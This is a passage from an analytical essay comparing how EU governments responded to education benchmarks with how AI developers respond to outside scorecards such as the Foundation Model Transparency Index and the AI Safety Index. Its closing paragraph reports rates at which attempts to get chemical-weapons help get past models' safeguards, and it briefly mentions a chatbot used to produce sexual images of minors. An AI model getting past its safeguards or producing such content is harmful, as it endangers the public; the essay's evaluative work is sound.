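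The conclusions give no reason for this. The wording suggests governments were worried about cost and EU interference in what schools teach. Embarrassment may also have played a part, since the survey had found that only 14% of pupils in France and 9% in England reached the independent level, compared with 82% in Sweden and Malta. When ministers adopted the study abroad targets, by contrast, there were no national results to embarrass anyone. Two cases can't prove that governments accept targets more readily when nobody knows how they are doing, but a lack of data was clearly not what stopped the language benchmark in 2014.

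The European Commission raised the question again in its *Comprehensive approach to the teaching and learning of languages* (2018), arguing that a benchmark could encourage better language teaching. Ministers did not include a language benchmark among the seven targets they adopted in 2021.

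## What governments did with the yearly report

In spring 2018 the European Commission asked governments what they thought of ET 2020, including the benchmarks and the Monitor. It received 24 replies from 23 member states, because Belgium's Dutch-speaking and French-speaking authorities answered separately. Fifteen respondents called the benchmarks effective or useful, but only five said the Monitor had stimulated a reform.

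These results appear in the European Commission's *Assessment of tools and deliverables under the framework for European cooperation* (2019), which the consultancies ICF and Technopolis wrote for it. The consultants looked at ET 2020 as a whole, mostly at its working groups and study visits, and spent little more than a page on the Monitor. They analysed the replies, interviewed 87 people and ran two online surveys. One survey went to 687 people who had taken part in ET 2020 activities, and 129 (19%) completed it. The other went to 338 people with a looser connection, and 77 (23%) completed it.

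The consultants give the governments' answers as percentages. The counts in the table follow from the 24 replies.

| What governments said in 2018 | Share of replies | Number of replies |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmarks were effective or useful | 62.5% | 15 |
| The Monitor stimulated national debate | just over 40% | 10 |
| They used the Monitor's comparisons as evidence for policy | a quarter | 6 |
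| The Monitor stimulated policy reform | 20% | 5 |
| The number of indicators and benchmarks should stay limited | about a third | 8 |

In interviews, officials said they used the figures to see where their country stood and to win arguments at home, either by drawing attention to a problem or by justifying spending. Most of the examples came from countries doing badly on the relevant indicator, such as early leaving, but officials in countries that were doing better used the figures too.

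Governments widely agreed that they did not want new benchmarks, and two warned against treating the existing ones as a ranking. Many openly asked for different age groups in the pre-school and early leaving indicators, to match their own school systems. The request was not unreasonable, since children start school at different ages across countries, but the consultants thought the change would make countries harder to compare. Ministers kept the age group for early leaving in 2021, and when they changed the one for pre-school, they made the target harder.

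Governments' resistance to new benchmarks suggests that they found the existing ones at least slightly uncomfortable. They may also have resisted because of cost, since every new indicator means more data to collect.

### How far to trust the answers

The governments were answering the body that publishes the Monitor, and their answers about ET 2020 in general were very polite. Of the 24 that replied, 22 said the framework had been useful for preparing, testing or carrying out reforms. Only five linked the Monitor to a reform, and the true number could be even smaller. But if officials answered in their own words, a government that did not mention a reform was not necessarily denying one. The same problem would arise if the publisher of an AI scorecard asked developers whether the scorecard had changed anything.

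The officials who answered the Commission's questions may not have known what their governments did with the report. The questions went to education ministries and to countries' permanent representations in Brussels, and officials who deal with the EU often have little to do with policy at home. Alexiadou and Lange (2013) found that the UK assigned few resources to EU cooperation on education, and that its domestic policy teams had limited contact with the civil servants who worked on it. Štremfel and Lajh, in *Implementing EU Lifelong Learning Policy Through Open Method of Coordination*, describe a similar separation in the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Slovenia in the years before ET 2020. Each education ministry had a single unit for EU affairs, and officials in other departments often regarded EU tasks as a burden.

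Greece, Spain, Italy, Lithuania and Luxembourg did not reply to the consultation. Spain had the highest early leaving rate in the EU, and Italy was one of the two countries with the lowest tertiary attainment. If the Monitor had the most influence on countries with poor results, the consultation may have missed some of that influence.

The surveys and interviews are weaker evidence than the consultation. The consultants acknowledge that the surveys are not statistically representative. The 23% response rate for one survey is also too high, because they sent that survey to two academic networks with 77 members in total and also posted a public link to it on Commission web pages. Counting the networks alone, the rate is about 19%. Nearly 70% of those who answered the other survey worked for a ministry or one of its agencies. Of the 87 interviewees, 30 were Commission officials, represented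 EU-level organisations or had helped to design the materials being assessed.

The consultants also wrote ten case studies, but they chose countries where they had already seen clear signs of influence, so the cases can show that ET 2020 sometimes affected policy, but not how often. There was also no comparison group, since every member state received the Monitor.

### Where comparison seems to have changed policy

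Some researchers call the use of published comparisons to steer schools "governing by numbers". Common definitions make very different school systems comparable, and publication shows each government and its newspapers where the country stands. A minister then has to explain a gap that few people had noticed, and may act on it without any order from Brussels.

In *National policy brokering and the construction of the European Education Space*, Grek, Lawn and colleagues (2009) looked for this process in England, Scotland, Finland and Sweden. They interviewed "policy brokers", officials who worked between their own ministry and international bodies. Swedish officials said PISA got issues onto the political agenda quickly. In an earlier study that Grek and colleagues cite, Finnish policymakers thought international rankings clearly affected policy, especially in countries that came out below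 average. This fits the consultants' 2018 findings, in which most examples came from countries with poor results.

Bulgaria is the best example of the benchmarks influencing policy. In October 2015 its government adopted a reform of pre-school and school education. One of the main goals was to raise attendance among children aged four to seven, almost exactly the group the pre-school indicator covers. The government also tried to lower the age of compulsory attendance, and according to the consultants, ET 2020 activities were very important in the national debate about that age. They attribute the reform partly to the benchmark and partly to an EU framework on pre-school quality, which came out while the government was drafting its law.

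Even here, the effect on children was slow to appear. In 2018 only about 82% of Bulgarian children in the age group attended, and in 2020 the country was still moving towards compulsory attendance from age four. The government had also decided to write a new education law before it read the framework, so the EU material probably changed only the law's content.

Influence can also work by changing how officials think. The consultants found that ET 2020 had its strongest effects on the individuals who took part, and governments said that cooperation had given them a common language for discussing education. *Education Policy Convergence through the Open Method of Coordination*, a 2010 article in a European research journal, makes the related argument that the method carries a particular set of ideas about education into national policy. Drachenberg, in *New forms of integration through soft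 policy-making*, goes further and argues that the open method fundamentally changed the EU's involvement in education. That is plausible, since the EU had no numeric targets for schools before 2000. But the EU's role could grow without national governments changing what they do.

### Figures in support of existing plans

In the Polish case study, by contrast, the consultants say that the idea for a system to track graduates in the job market did not come from ET 2020. Poland developed the system between 2010 and 2014, and hosted an ET 2020 seminar on the subject only in September 2015, after the general design was finished. The seminar gave the Polish government approval from abroad, which helped it overcome objections at home, including from universities in regions with few jobs.

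Grek and colleagues argue that this is common, and that policy brokers use the Commission's demands for data to justify the direction of national policy. Their interview extracts are better evidence of officials' attitudes than of particular decisions, so they cannot show how common it is. In the extracts, Swedish officials said the European indicators matched Sweden's own goals fairly well and that Sweden had already achieved what the EU had agreed. An English official thought influence was almost going the other way, from England to Europe. Alexiadou and Lange likewise found that British policymakers presented national and EU policy as a good fit, and they interpret this as a way of deflecting EU influence.

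A national policy can match a European document without having been caused by it. The consultants compared ten ET 2020 products with recent national measures. For one product, an online collection of good practice in higher education, they found matching measures in 27 of the 28 member states, but they warn that such matches show only a correlation. Governments' own reports don't establish the cause either. In *Education and Training in Europe 2020*, which sets national reforms against the benchmarks, EU countries list measures against early leaving at several levels of education, but such a list can't show why governments adopted them. Štremfel and Lajh note that some researchers suspect governments of using such reports to express "symbolic compliance" with EU goals. They add that the OECD had been discussing lifelong learning for years before the EU took up the idea, so a government may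 have adopted a policy from abroad that didn't come from the EU.

The consultants found that ET 2020 had the most impact when its work coincided with a reform debate already under way in a country, which supports the sceptics. In Slovenia, the education ministry wanted a 2017 law to give apprentices the right to be paid, in line with a European framework the ministry had helped to write. Employers objected, and the government left pay out of the law, evidently because organised opposition at home influenced it more than European arguments did.

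Still, the two explanations partly overlap. If the Polish government could not have overcome the universities' objections without support from abroad, then ET 2020 did change policy, even though it added no new idea. Nobody has established which reforms would have happened without the Monitor, or whether they would have happened at the same time. The evidence suggests that the figures more often affected the timing of reforms, and the arguments for them, than their direction. Much the same happened in Austria, where the tertiary benchmark made an old complaint about the status of vocational diplomas more urgent.

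### Recommendations and money

On average, member states fully implemented only about 10% of the European Semester's recommendations, according to the UK Department for Education's *Review of the Balance of Competences* (2014), a study of the EU's role in education. The figure comes from a European Parliament study and covers every policy area, not just education. It leaves out recommendations that governments carried out in part, so it probably understates the recommendations' effect.

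The Department for Education criticised the process as well as the results. The Commission adopted its proposals on 2 June 2014 and gave governments until the next day to comment in writing. A committee of officials then discussed fifty recommendations in three days, and employment ministers agreed them on 19 June. The Department thought this left almost no time for serious discussion. It also complained that the texts on education were generic. One called for a national strategy to prevent early leaving, which a government could satisfy by publishing a document.

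The EU's rules on funding contained a similar weakness. From 2013, a member state had to show that it had a national or regional strategy for reducing early leaving before it could spend European Social Fund money on the problem. The rules explicitly barred the Commission from judging the strategy's content, so governments had a good financial reason to write a strategy but much less reason to make sure it was good.

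EU funding may nevertheless have influenced governments more than comparisons between countries did. Štremfel and Lajh report that the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Slovenia all made wide use of the Social Fund to pay for education reforms, and conclude that the three countries achieved relatively good results on the EU's goals without using the open method to its full potential. Slovakia also faced pressure from EU law. In 2015 the Commission opened an infringement procedure, the formal process for a suspected breach of EU law, over discrimination in Slovak schools. After an ET 2020 seminar in 2017, Slovakia was considering reforms to the education of Roma children, but the infringement procedure may also have influenced those reforms, so it is hard to say how much the seminar contributed.

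The British review does contain some evidence in favour of the recommendations. Some member states acknowledged that the recommendations can support difficult reforms at home, and even start them. The Department had little reason to exaggerate this, since the British government opposed a larger role for the EU in education.

### National targets that were easy or absent

The United Kingdom was the only member state that refused to set national targets for early leaving and tertiary attainment. The Department for Education says that setting targets did not fit the government's general approach, and that the government did not think the EU should set and monitor targets in an area that was the responsibility of member states. The first reason is believable, because the official table of *Europe 2020 targets* shows that the UK set no targets for employment or research spending either. The government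 reported figures it already published, such as attainment in England at ages 16 and 19, instead of the EU's two indicators.

The UK faced no visible penalty for refusing. Ministers continued to ignore the British figures that the Commission still published every year. The Department found very little evidence that EU cooperation had influenced education policy in the UK, and James Relly and Keep, in *Development and challenges between supranational strategies and national traditions*, agree that only a few EU initiatives, such as Erasmus, took hold there.

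One group of academics told the review that the EU may have had little effect on British policy towards early leaving because the UK had set no target. But the British rate changed much as rates did elsewhere. In 2014 the Department put it at 12.4%, against an EU average of 12%. The EU averages for 2019 with and without the UK imply a British rate of about 11%. That would be a fall of about 1.4 points, compared with 1.7 for the whole EU, although rounding makes the British estimate uncertain by most of a point either way. This is weak evidence because it comes from one country, but if national targets had a strong effect, the UK should have fallen further behind.

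Other governments set themselves easy targets. Slovakia aimed for an early leaving rate of 6%, which was higher than its 2009 rate of 4.9%, and still missed the target, with 8.3% in 2019. Romania chose 11.3%, which was easier than the EU's 10%, and in 2020 its rate was above 15%. Cedefop's *How many young people leave education and training too early* counts 15 countries that had reached their national targets by 2020, but because the targets were so uneven, the count is a poor measure of which governments made an effort.

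### What changed in the statistics

Most of the figures in the Monitor would exist without the benchmarks, because governments would still run the Labour Force Survey and the OECD would still run PISA. The law that requires governments to supply data on adult learning, including through the Adult Education Survey, dates from 2008, a year before ministers adopted the first benchmarks for 2020. The earlier targets for 2010 may have encouraged that law, however.

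The benchmarks' clearest effect on statistics was the count of graduates who had studied abroad, which governments had to supply from 2013. The benchmarks also helped bring about the Labour Force Survey's new question about learning over twelve months, because the old target had drawn attention to the faults of the four-week window. Fourteen member states took part in the Commission's 2011 language survey, but governments had much less reason to keep measuring after ministers turned down the language benchmark.

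The Welsh Government complained to the British review that an EU questionnaire on vocational training was burdensome, and that the countries filling it in had little idea what benefit they got from it. A participant at one of the review's meetings suggested that the EU might be doing the OECD's work "more expensively and less efficiently". The Commission and the OECD had agreed in 2012 to share education data, a step towards reducing the overlap.

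There is only thin evidence that subjects without an indicator lost attention. In interviews by Grek and colleagues, Swedish officials described PISA as a strong influence on policy, and the researchers note a risk that schools would neglect traditional Swedish values such as equality, tolerance and critical thinking in favour of what is easy to test. The interviews took place before the 2020 benchmarks existed, concern PISA much more than the Monitor, and record a worry without measuring any loss. Confirming a loss would take data such as how schools divided their lesson time before and after the tests became important.

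At EU level, governments showed little sign of losing interest in subjects without a benchmark. Six of the ten ET 2020 products that the consultants examined dealt with such subjects, including digital skills, citizenship, apprenticeships and teachers' careers. In 2018 governments also asked for more work on digital education, migration and common European values, although none of these had a benchmark and the same governments did not want one.

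## Outside scorecards of AI developers

European governments adopted the education benchmarks themselves, and their experts helped define the indicators. AI developers have much less say over scorecards. Outside groups choose the criteria, collect the evidence and publish the results, whether or not a company cooperates.

Two scorecards have come out often enough to compare one edition with the next. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and several other universities, counts what a developer discloses about its main model. The AI Safety Index, by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, grades companies on how they manage risk.

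### A hundred yes-or-no questions

A foundation model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is a large model that people can adapt to many tasks. The Transparency Index has 100 indicators worth one point each. In 2025, 34 of them covered what goes into a model (training data, labour, computing power), 30 covered the model itself, including its risks, and 36 covered what happens after release. A developer earns each point by publishing the information, whatever it shows, so a company that reports very high electricity use gets the same credit as one that reports very low use.

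For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) asked 23 companies for a report covering all 100 indicators and gave them four weeks, or up to six on request. Two team members scored every answer separately. They agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then received its draft scores and had a week to send a first response. Companies clarified or corrected their answers on an average of 18.9 indicators after seeing these drafts, and scores rose by an average of 9.7 points, almost a quarter of the final average. A company that ignores its draft scores may therefore miss out on many points.

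The total is a poor measure of safety because most of the indicators cover other topics. The table shows the share of points that six companies earned in three areas.

| Company | Total score, 2025 | Computing power (9 indicators) | Risks (5) | Safeguards in the model (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Writer | 72 | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Anthropic | 46 | 0% | 60% | 80% |
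| Google | 41 | 11% | 20% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Meta | 31 | 22% | 20% | 0% |

OpenAI's total is half that of Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, but OpenAI disclosed more about risks and safeguards. The scorecard's ten or so questions on those topics are therefore a better safety indicator than its total.

### New disclosures in 2024

The first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in October 2023, scored ten developers on 100 indicators. The team searched for public information on each developer, and the average score was 37. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* covered 14 developers and kept the same indicators. This time the companies wrote their own reports, and the average rose to 58.

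Part of that rise could reflect the new method, since a company knows better than an outsider where its documents are. But the companies also published previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which probably explains most of the 21-point rise in the average score. For three smaller developers (AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer), about half of all their points came from these new disclosures.

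Some of these disclosures were easy for the companies to make. Several gained points by stating that they had not used human labour to create training data, and others by explaining how they enforced their usage rules. More substantially, several companies revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used.

A similar effect appeared in 2025. Sixteen companies had promised the Biden administration that they would protect their models from theft. An earlier study cited by Wan and colleagues found that eleven of them had published nothing about this by the end of 2024. In the 2025 edition, eight of the 13 scored companies described their security measures, and the team reports that some did so because of the Index. The two counts cover different companies, so comparing them doesn't show the size of the effect. Still, the new disclosures are better evidence of influence than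 anything governments said about the Monitor, because they appeared in reports that companies wrote for the Index. The EU benchmark on study abroad had a similar effect on statistics.

### Why the average fell in 2025

The average transparency score fell to 40.7 in 2025. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), an announcement by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, presented the fall as the industry withholding key information. But the 2025 average and the earlier one cover different sets of companies, with only nine developers in both editions.

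| Company | Score in 2024 | Score in 2025 | Change | Author of the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 | IBM |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 | Writer |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 | Amazon |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 | Index team |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 | Google |
| AI21 Labs | up to 75 | 66 | −1 to −9 | AI21 Labs |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 | OpenAI |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 | Meta |
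| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 | Index team |

Most of these changes come from the paper and the project's web page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Neither gives the exact change for AI21 Labs, but its score fell by less than ten points. In one passage, the paper also gives Anthropic 43 points and Meta 28, but only 46 and 31 fit the published average.

The nine companies' scores fell by five to six points on average, about a third of the total drop of 17 points. The rest of the drop came from changes in the sample.

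| Step | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 developers in 2024 | 58 | |
| Without the five that the team did not score again | about 55 | about −3 |
| The remaining nine in 2025 | 49.2 | −5 to −6 |
| With four newcomers | 40.7 | −8.5 |

The newcomers were xAI and the image company Midjourney, with 14 points each, and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek, with 26 and 32. None of them submitted a report. Adding them was reasonable because all four are important companies, but the resulting change in the average doesn't show whether transparency declined. Brexit also changed the EU averages by changing which countries were counted, though by 1.3 points at most.

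The average score of the nine fell only slightly, but some individual scores rose or fell very sharply. The seven that wrote their own reports in both years lost only one or two points on average, because the gains of IBM and Writer almost offset the losses of the other five.

Stricter questions explain some of the losses. For 2025, the team kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones. A developer could previously earn a point by describing its model's abilities as "text generation", for example, but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

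But the team also made some indicators easier to meet, partly after talking to companies. It now asks for the five largest sources of data instead of all. A developer that lacks a piece of information, such as the energy use of a rented data centre, also gets credit if it says so and names the company that has the information.

The new rule on missing information may have helped the highest-scoring companies. IBM earned 80% of the points for usage data and Writer earned 100%, although no company published detailed figures on how much people used its model. Both explained that their business customers held much of that information.

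The nine unchanged indicators allow a fairer comparison, and Wan and colleagues found several cases in which a company disclosed something in 2024 but not in 2025.

- AI21 Labs had given the size of its training data and the energy and emissions from training, but gave none of these for its new model.
- OpenAI no longer named the company that supplied its computing power.
- Meta gave the type of chip it had used but not the number.
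- OpenAI had described in detail how it enforced its usage rules for GPT-4, but published much less on this for its later model o3.

The paper gives examples of such withdrawals but doesn't count them. Still, nine indicators can explain at most nine points, so at least 20 of the 29 points Meta lost, and 28 of Mistral's 37, came from indicators that the team had changed or added. Companies may have withdrawn information on those indicators too. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, the model scored in 2025. Mistral's 2024 score was for a model that anyone could download, and its 2025 score was for a closed one.

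Rescoring the 2024 reports with the 2025 questions would show how much of the fall in scores came from the stricter rules. Eurostat faced a similar problem when it adopted the new version of ISCED in 2014. Without that rescoring, the safest conclusion is that Meta, Mistral and OpenAI became less open, IBM and Writer became more open, and the industry's overall change is unclear.

### The companies that did not submit

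Participation fell much more clearly than transparency. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies that the Stanford CRFM team contacted submitted a report (74%). In 2025 only seven of 23 did (30%), and all seven had taken part the year before. They were IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta, according to CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The team wrote reports for six other companies that it considered too important to leave out, including Anthropic and Mistral, which had written their own in 2024.

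The remaining ten companies have no score for 2025. Zhipu AI and Stability AI did not reply, while 01.AI, Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia declined. One company said it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy. A third argued that this kind of transparency was inappropriate for companies that sell to businesses. That argument is hard to accept, because the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses.

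The team also scores companies that refuse to write their own reports. Companies that wrote reports averaged 54 points, and the six others averaged 25. Some of this gap reflects real differences in openness. On six indicators that a company can satisfy only by releasing something publicly, such as code or terms of use, the companies with their own reports averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5. The much narrower gap on these indicators suggests that a low total partly reflects unwillingness to write a report.

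A company's score also depends on how well the researchers search. For the six companies without reports, they ran an AI agent alongside their own search. The agent found additional information on an average of 13 indicators per company and missed information on eight.

Anthropic's case shows that a company can participate partially. It did not write a report, but its staff discussed the draft at length with the team. For 27 indicators, it gave the same answer, that the information was proprietary. Amazon acknowledged that it did not disclose the information for 33 indicators, and Google acknowledged the same for 30. Google gave more specific reasons, for example that figures on computing power could help competitors work out its methods. Some of these reasons are probably sincere, and they are more useful than silence because readers can judge whether they make sense.

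Refusing to answer has little consequence for companies that have no score. Microsoft and Apple are missing from the 2025 table, whereas the Monitor still included figures for Spain and Italy when they did not answer the Commission's consultation in 2018.

### IBM at the top and large developers in the middle

IBM earned every point for data, labour and computing, and six of its points were for disclosures that no other company made. In 2025 the team gave companies sample answers for the first time, and almost all of IBM's answers copied their format. IBM clearly wrote its report to score well, but the answers themselves were what the team wanted. IBM had to publish, for instance, that its model cost about $10 million to build. By contrast, a school that drills pupils on practice questions may raise its results without teaching them much.

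The risk of informing competitors also helps to explain why IBM was so open. Developers disclose least about the models that probably took the most computing power, and IBM's was small, so competitors had less to learn from it. The company also markets its models to businesses as trustworthy, so a high score helps it sell them. Stanford's institute has partnerships with both IBM and Google, which could raise doubts about IBM's record score. The team says the partnerships had no influence, and Google's 41 points suggest that a partnership is not enough to score well.

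Five of the scored developers belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported body for AI safety. Their scores are fairly close together, ranging from Meta's 31 to Anthropic's 46. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose. They suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one.

This would resemble the threshold effect, with rivals' scores setting the pass mark. The five companies' earlier scores are weak evidence for it. The gap between the highest and the lowest fell from 42 points in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 15 in 2025, but most of that change came from Amazon, which began with only 12 points. Among the other four, the gap was 18, 13 and 15 points, so they were hardly converging.

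A simpler explanation is that large developers lose points for saying little about data and computing, because they face copyright lawsuits and strong competition, but gain points for detailed policies on how people may use their models, which they have the staff to write. This would put them in the middle even if nobody at these companies had thought about the ranking. The similarity is also uneven. Anthropic and OpenAI have the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators, but Meta matches each of the other four on fewer than 70.

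No new edition seems to have followed in 2026, though Wan and colleagues published the 2025 study in a journal that year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the whole field, states that leading developers "are disclosing less", but it comes from the same institute as the 2025 study, so it is not independent confirmation.

### Letter grades from a panel

The Safety Index relies on judgement much more than the Transparency Index does. For the latest edition, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Future of Life Institute staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and organised it under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. A safety framework is a developer's policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do if a model becomes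 too dangerous. Existential safety covers plans for keeping control of AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

The Institute also sent each company a survey of 35 questions about matters companies rarely disclose, such as how they protect whistleblowers and who tests their models before release. Seven outside experts then gave each company letter grades in the domains the experts knew about. A company's grade in each domain is the average of the experts' grades, and its overall grade is the average of its six domain grades.

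Outsiders cannot check how the Safety Index's grades were reached. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator, and the Institute keeps the experts' individual grades confidential. The Institute also has to assume that companies' reports are truthful, because it cannot verify them. In this respect the Safety Index resembles the EU's joint reports, which relied on what governments said about themselves, more than it resembles PISA.

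The first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), came out in December 2024 and covered six companies. Since July 2025 a new edition has come out every six months, so companies can expect another grade within months. The table follows five of the original six companies. Scores are on a scale where a C is 2.0 and a D is 1.0.

| Company | December 2024 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
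|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ | C+ (at least 2.3) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | D− | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |

The 2024 grades come from United Nations University, and the 2025 grades from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). In the July 2026 report, OpenAI has a C in the results table but a C+ in the text. The C is correct, because OpenAI scored 0.02 points below 2.3, where a C+ begins on the Institute's scale. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also gives a C. Because the gap is so small, OpenAI's lower grade is not evidence of a real decline.

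All five companies improved in the first year. *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025), the Institute's press release for the July 2025 edition, reports incremental progress at some companies. After December 2025 the improvement stopped for all but Meta, the only one of the eight companies in both of the last two editions that clearly gained. xAI and DeepSeek lost about half a grade each, and Mistral, graded for the first time, came last with 0.33.

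The indicators and the grading panel changed between editions, as well as the companies' behaviour. In 2026 the Institute added indicators on serious incidents and military use. Both are in the current harms domain, where four of the eight companies still improved and two got worse. According to TIME, the first panel included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, who was not on the 2026 panel. With so few graders and no fixed weights, one strict new member can lower every company's grade.

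The grades for risk assessment suggest that something like this happened. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek all fell from around a D to an F within half a year, although the number of indicators stayed the same. The report doesn't mention anything the companies had stopped doing, only that they offered little of substance to assess. The panel may have become less willing to reward companies for publishing almost nothing.

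### Better grades for weaker promises

The panel's most serious finding in July 2026 was that the companies at the top (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models came close to a danger threshold. Some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. One expert wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

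The experts' comments describe the loss of the most important promise in Anthropic's safety framework, but the grades hardly show it. Anthropic's overall score fell by 0.01, and its grade for safety frameworks rose from a C+ to a B−, the best in that domain. Meta's grade for safety frameworks rose from a D+ to a C−. The panel credited Anthropic with the most detailed framework, including definitions, risk levels and outside review, and those details are valuable. But a reader who looked only at the grades would conclude that Anthropic's framework had improved.

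Any average has this weakness, but it matters more here because the lost promise was the part that would have cost the company most. If a developer can offset dropping an expensive commitment by describing cheaper ones in more detail, its grade will reward good documentation. The EU's funding rules on early leaving had the same fault.

The Future of Life Institute also lists what each company could do to raise its next score "with relatively modest effort", as the web version puts it. Some items, such as publishing a whistleblowing policy, do require only modest effort, but others require more, including the one that asks Anthropic to restore its promise to pause. A company that wants a better grade with little work will naturally start by publishing documents.

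### Did any company change because of its grade?

Meta is the best candidate for a developer that has responded to being graded. Its grade rose from an F in the scorecard's first edition to a D+ in July 2026, and it moved from sixth place to fourth in the last half-year. The panel noted a more detailed safety framework, more testing and a greater willingness to discuss extreme risks.

The Institute does not claim that its grades caused this, however. In the main text of its 2026 report, it links the fuller frameworks at Meta and four other companies to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the EU, and it connects Meta's change of attitude with the company's new leadership. All the large developers face those deadlines, so there is no comparison group to show what they would have done without a scorecard. The lack of a comparison group also made it hard to judge what the Monitor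 had changed.

Survey responses are a small test of whether companies care about their grades, since those that do have a good reason to answer. Kulp (2025), in *It’s ‘kind of jarring’*, reports that five of eight companies answered for the December 2025 edition. In 2026, five of nine answered: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. xAI did not answer for the first time since the Index began, so at least one of the five had not answered for the previous edition. Interest among the companies has therefore been roughly stable, while participation in the Transparency Index collapsed. Answering 35 survey questions is less work than reporting on 100 indicators, and the survey doesn't ask for trade secrets.

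xAI's silence coincided with its fall from fourth place to seventh. Answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators, and a company that doesn't answer also gives the panel less evidence to work with. But the panel had weightier reasons for the low grade. It pointed to large gaps in xAI's risk testing and to reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to produce sexual images of minors. The low grades may have discouraged xAI from cooperating, or the company may have lost interest in safety and in the survey at the same time.

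### How independent are the graders?

The Institute has strong views on what developers should do. In 2023 it published an open letter calling for a pause in training large models, which drew 30,000 signatures, and in early 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. One of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and another is the company's stance on safety laws. A developer could fairly object that these criteria measure agreement with the Institute as well as safe conduct.

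Several panel members are also campaigners or outspoken critics. Sneha Revanur leads Encode, a group that advocates AI regulation. David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, called the companies' lack of progress "scandalous" in a comment published with the results. The Institute says it chose experts without conflicts of interest, presumably meaning financial ones. People who worry about AI are often those who know most about its risks, so excluding them would make the panel less competent. Even so, a company can dismiss a panel with these members more easily than an education minister can dismiss the OECD.

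Some signs suggest that the grades do not simply reward agreement with the Institute. Only two of the 37 indicators concern the survey and the superintelligence statement, although without fixed weights nobody can say how much those two count. The staff also gave the panel background on Chinese law so that experts would not mark Chinese companies down merely for following different rules.

The Transparency Index offers a further check on the grades because its criteria contain almost no opinions about policy. Both scorecards cover the same eight companies and rank them in much the same order, with a rank correlation of about 0.8 between the 2025 transparency scores and the July 2026 grades. Anthropic comes first in both, and Google and OpenAI take the next two places. The largest difference is for DeepSeek, which ranks fourth for transparency and seventh for safety. The similar rankings are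 evidence against a strong bias towards particular companies, but they do not prove that the grades measure safety, because both scorecards depend on published documents and therefore favour companies that publish a lot.

### Scores without a target or a deadline

A higher score is better, but neither scorecard sets a level that companies should reach by a certain date, such as an average of 60 points by 2027 or a B by 2028. The scorecards are therefore more like the Monitor's tables of countries than like the EU benchmarks.

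Outside scorecards set no targets for AI developers, so some of the European responses cannot be observed among them. For tertiary attainment, anyone could check whether growth slowed after countries passed 40%. Without such a threshold, it is hard to tell whether a company that stops improving at a C+ decided that this was enough or ran out of easy improvements. A company also cannot miss a target. When the EU fell short on adult learning, everyone could calculate the gap, and the change to a new measure was visible because the old target had a number and a date. A developer whose grade stays at a D for three editions has failed to improve but has not broken any commitment.

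With an outside scorecard, outsiders control the definitions instead of the people being measured. Ministers who replaced a missed target had an interest in how the new one looked. The Stanford team had no missed target to hide when it rewrote 91 of its indicators, and its changes mostly made the companies' results look worse. The rewrite makes results just as hard to compare over time, but there is less reason to suspect the motive.

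The largest difference is probably that European governments had agreed to their benchmarks, however loosely, so the Commission could remind them of their own decision. AI developers never accepted the criteria of either scorecard. Of the 23 companies that the Stanford team contacted in 2025, 16 submitted no report, and they didn't have to explain why to anyone. A published goal, such as a B for safety frameworks by a stated year, would at least show whether companies stop improving once they reach it. It would also give them a reason to dispute what a B requires, and the Institute would find it hard to answer them as long as each expert chooses the weights.

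## Published safety test results for AI models

Scorecards grade developers mainly on what they publish about their own conduct, whereas safety tests examine the models. A tester gives the model a fixed set of requests or tasks, and a grader decides whether each response is acceptable. The result is usually a rate. For example, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by an AI testing company, gives the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons will get past a model's safeguards. The rate was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026.

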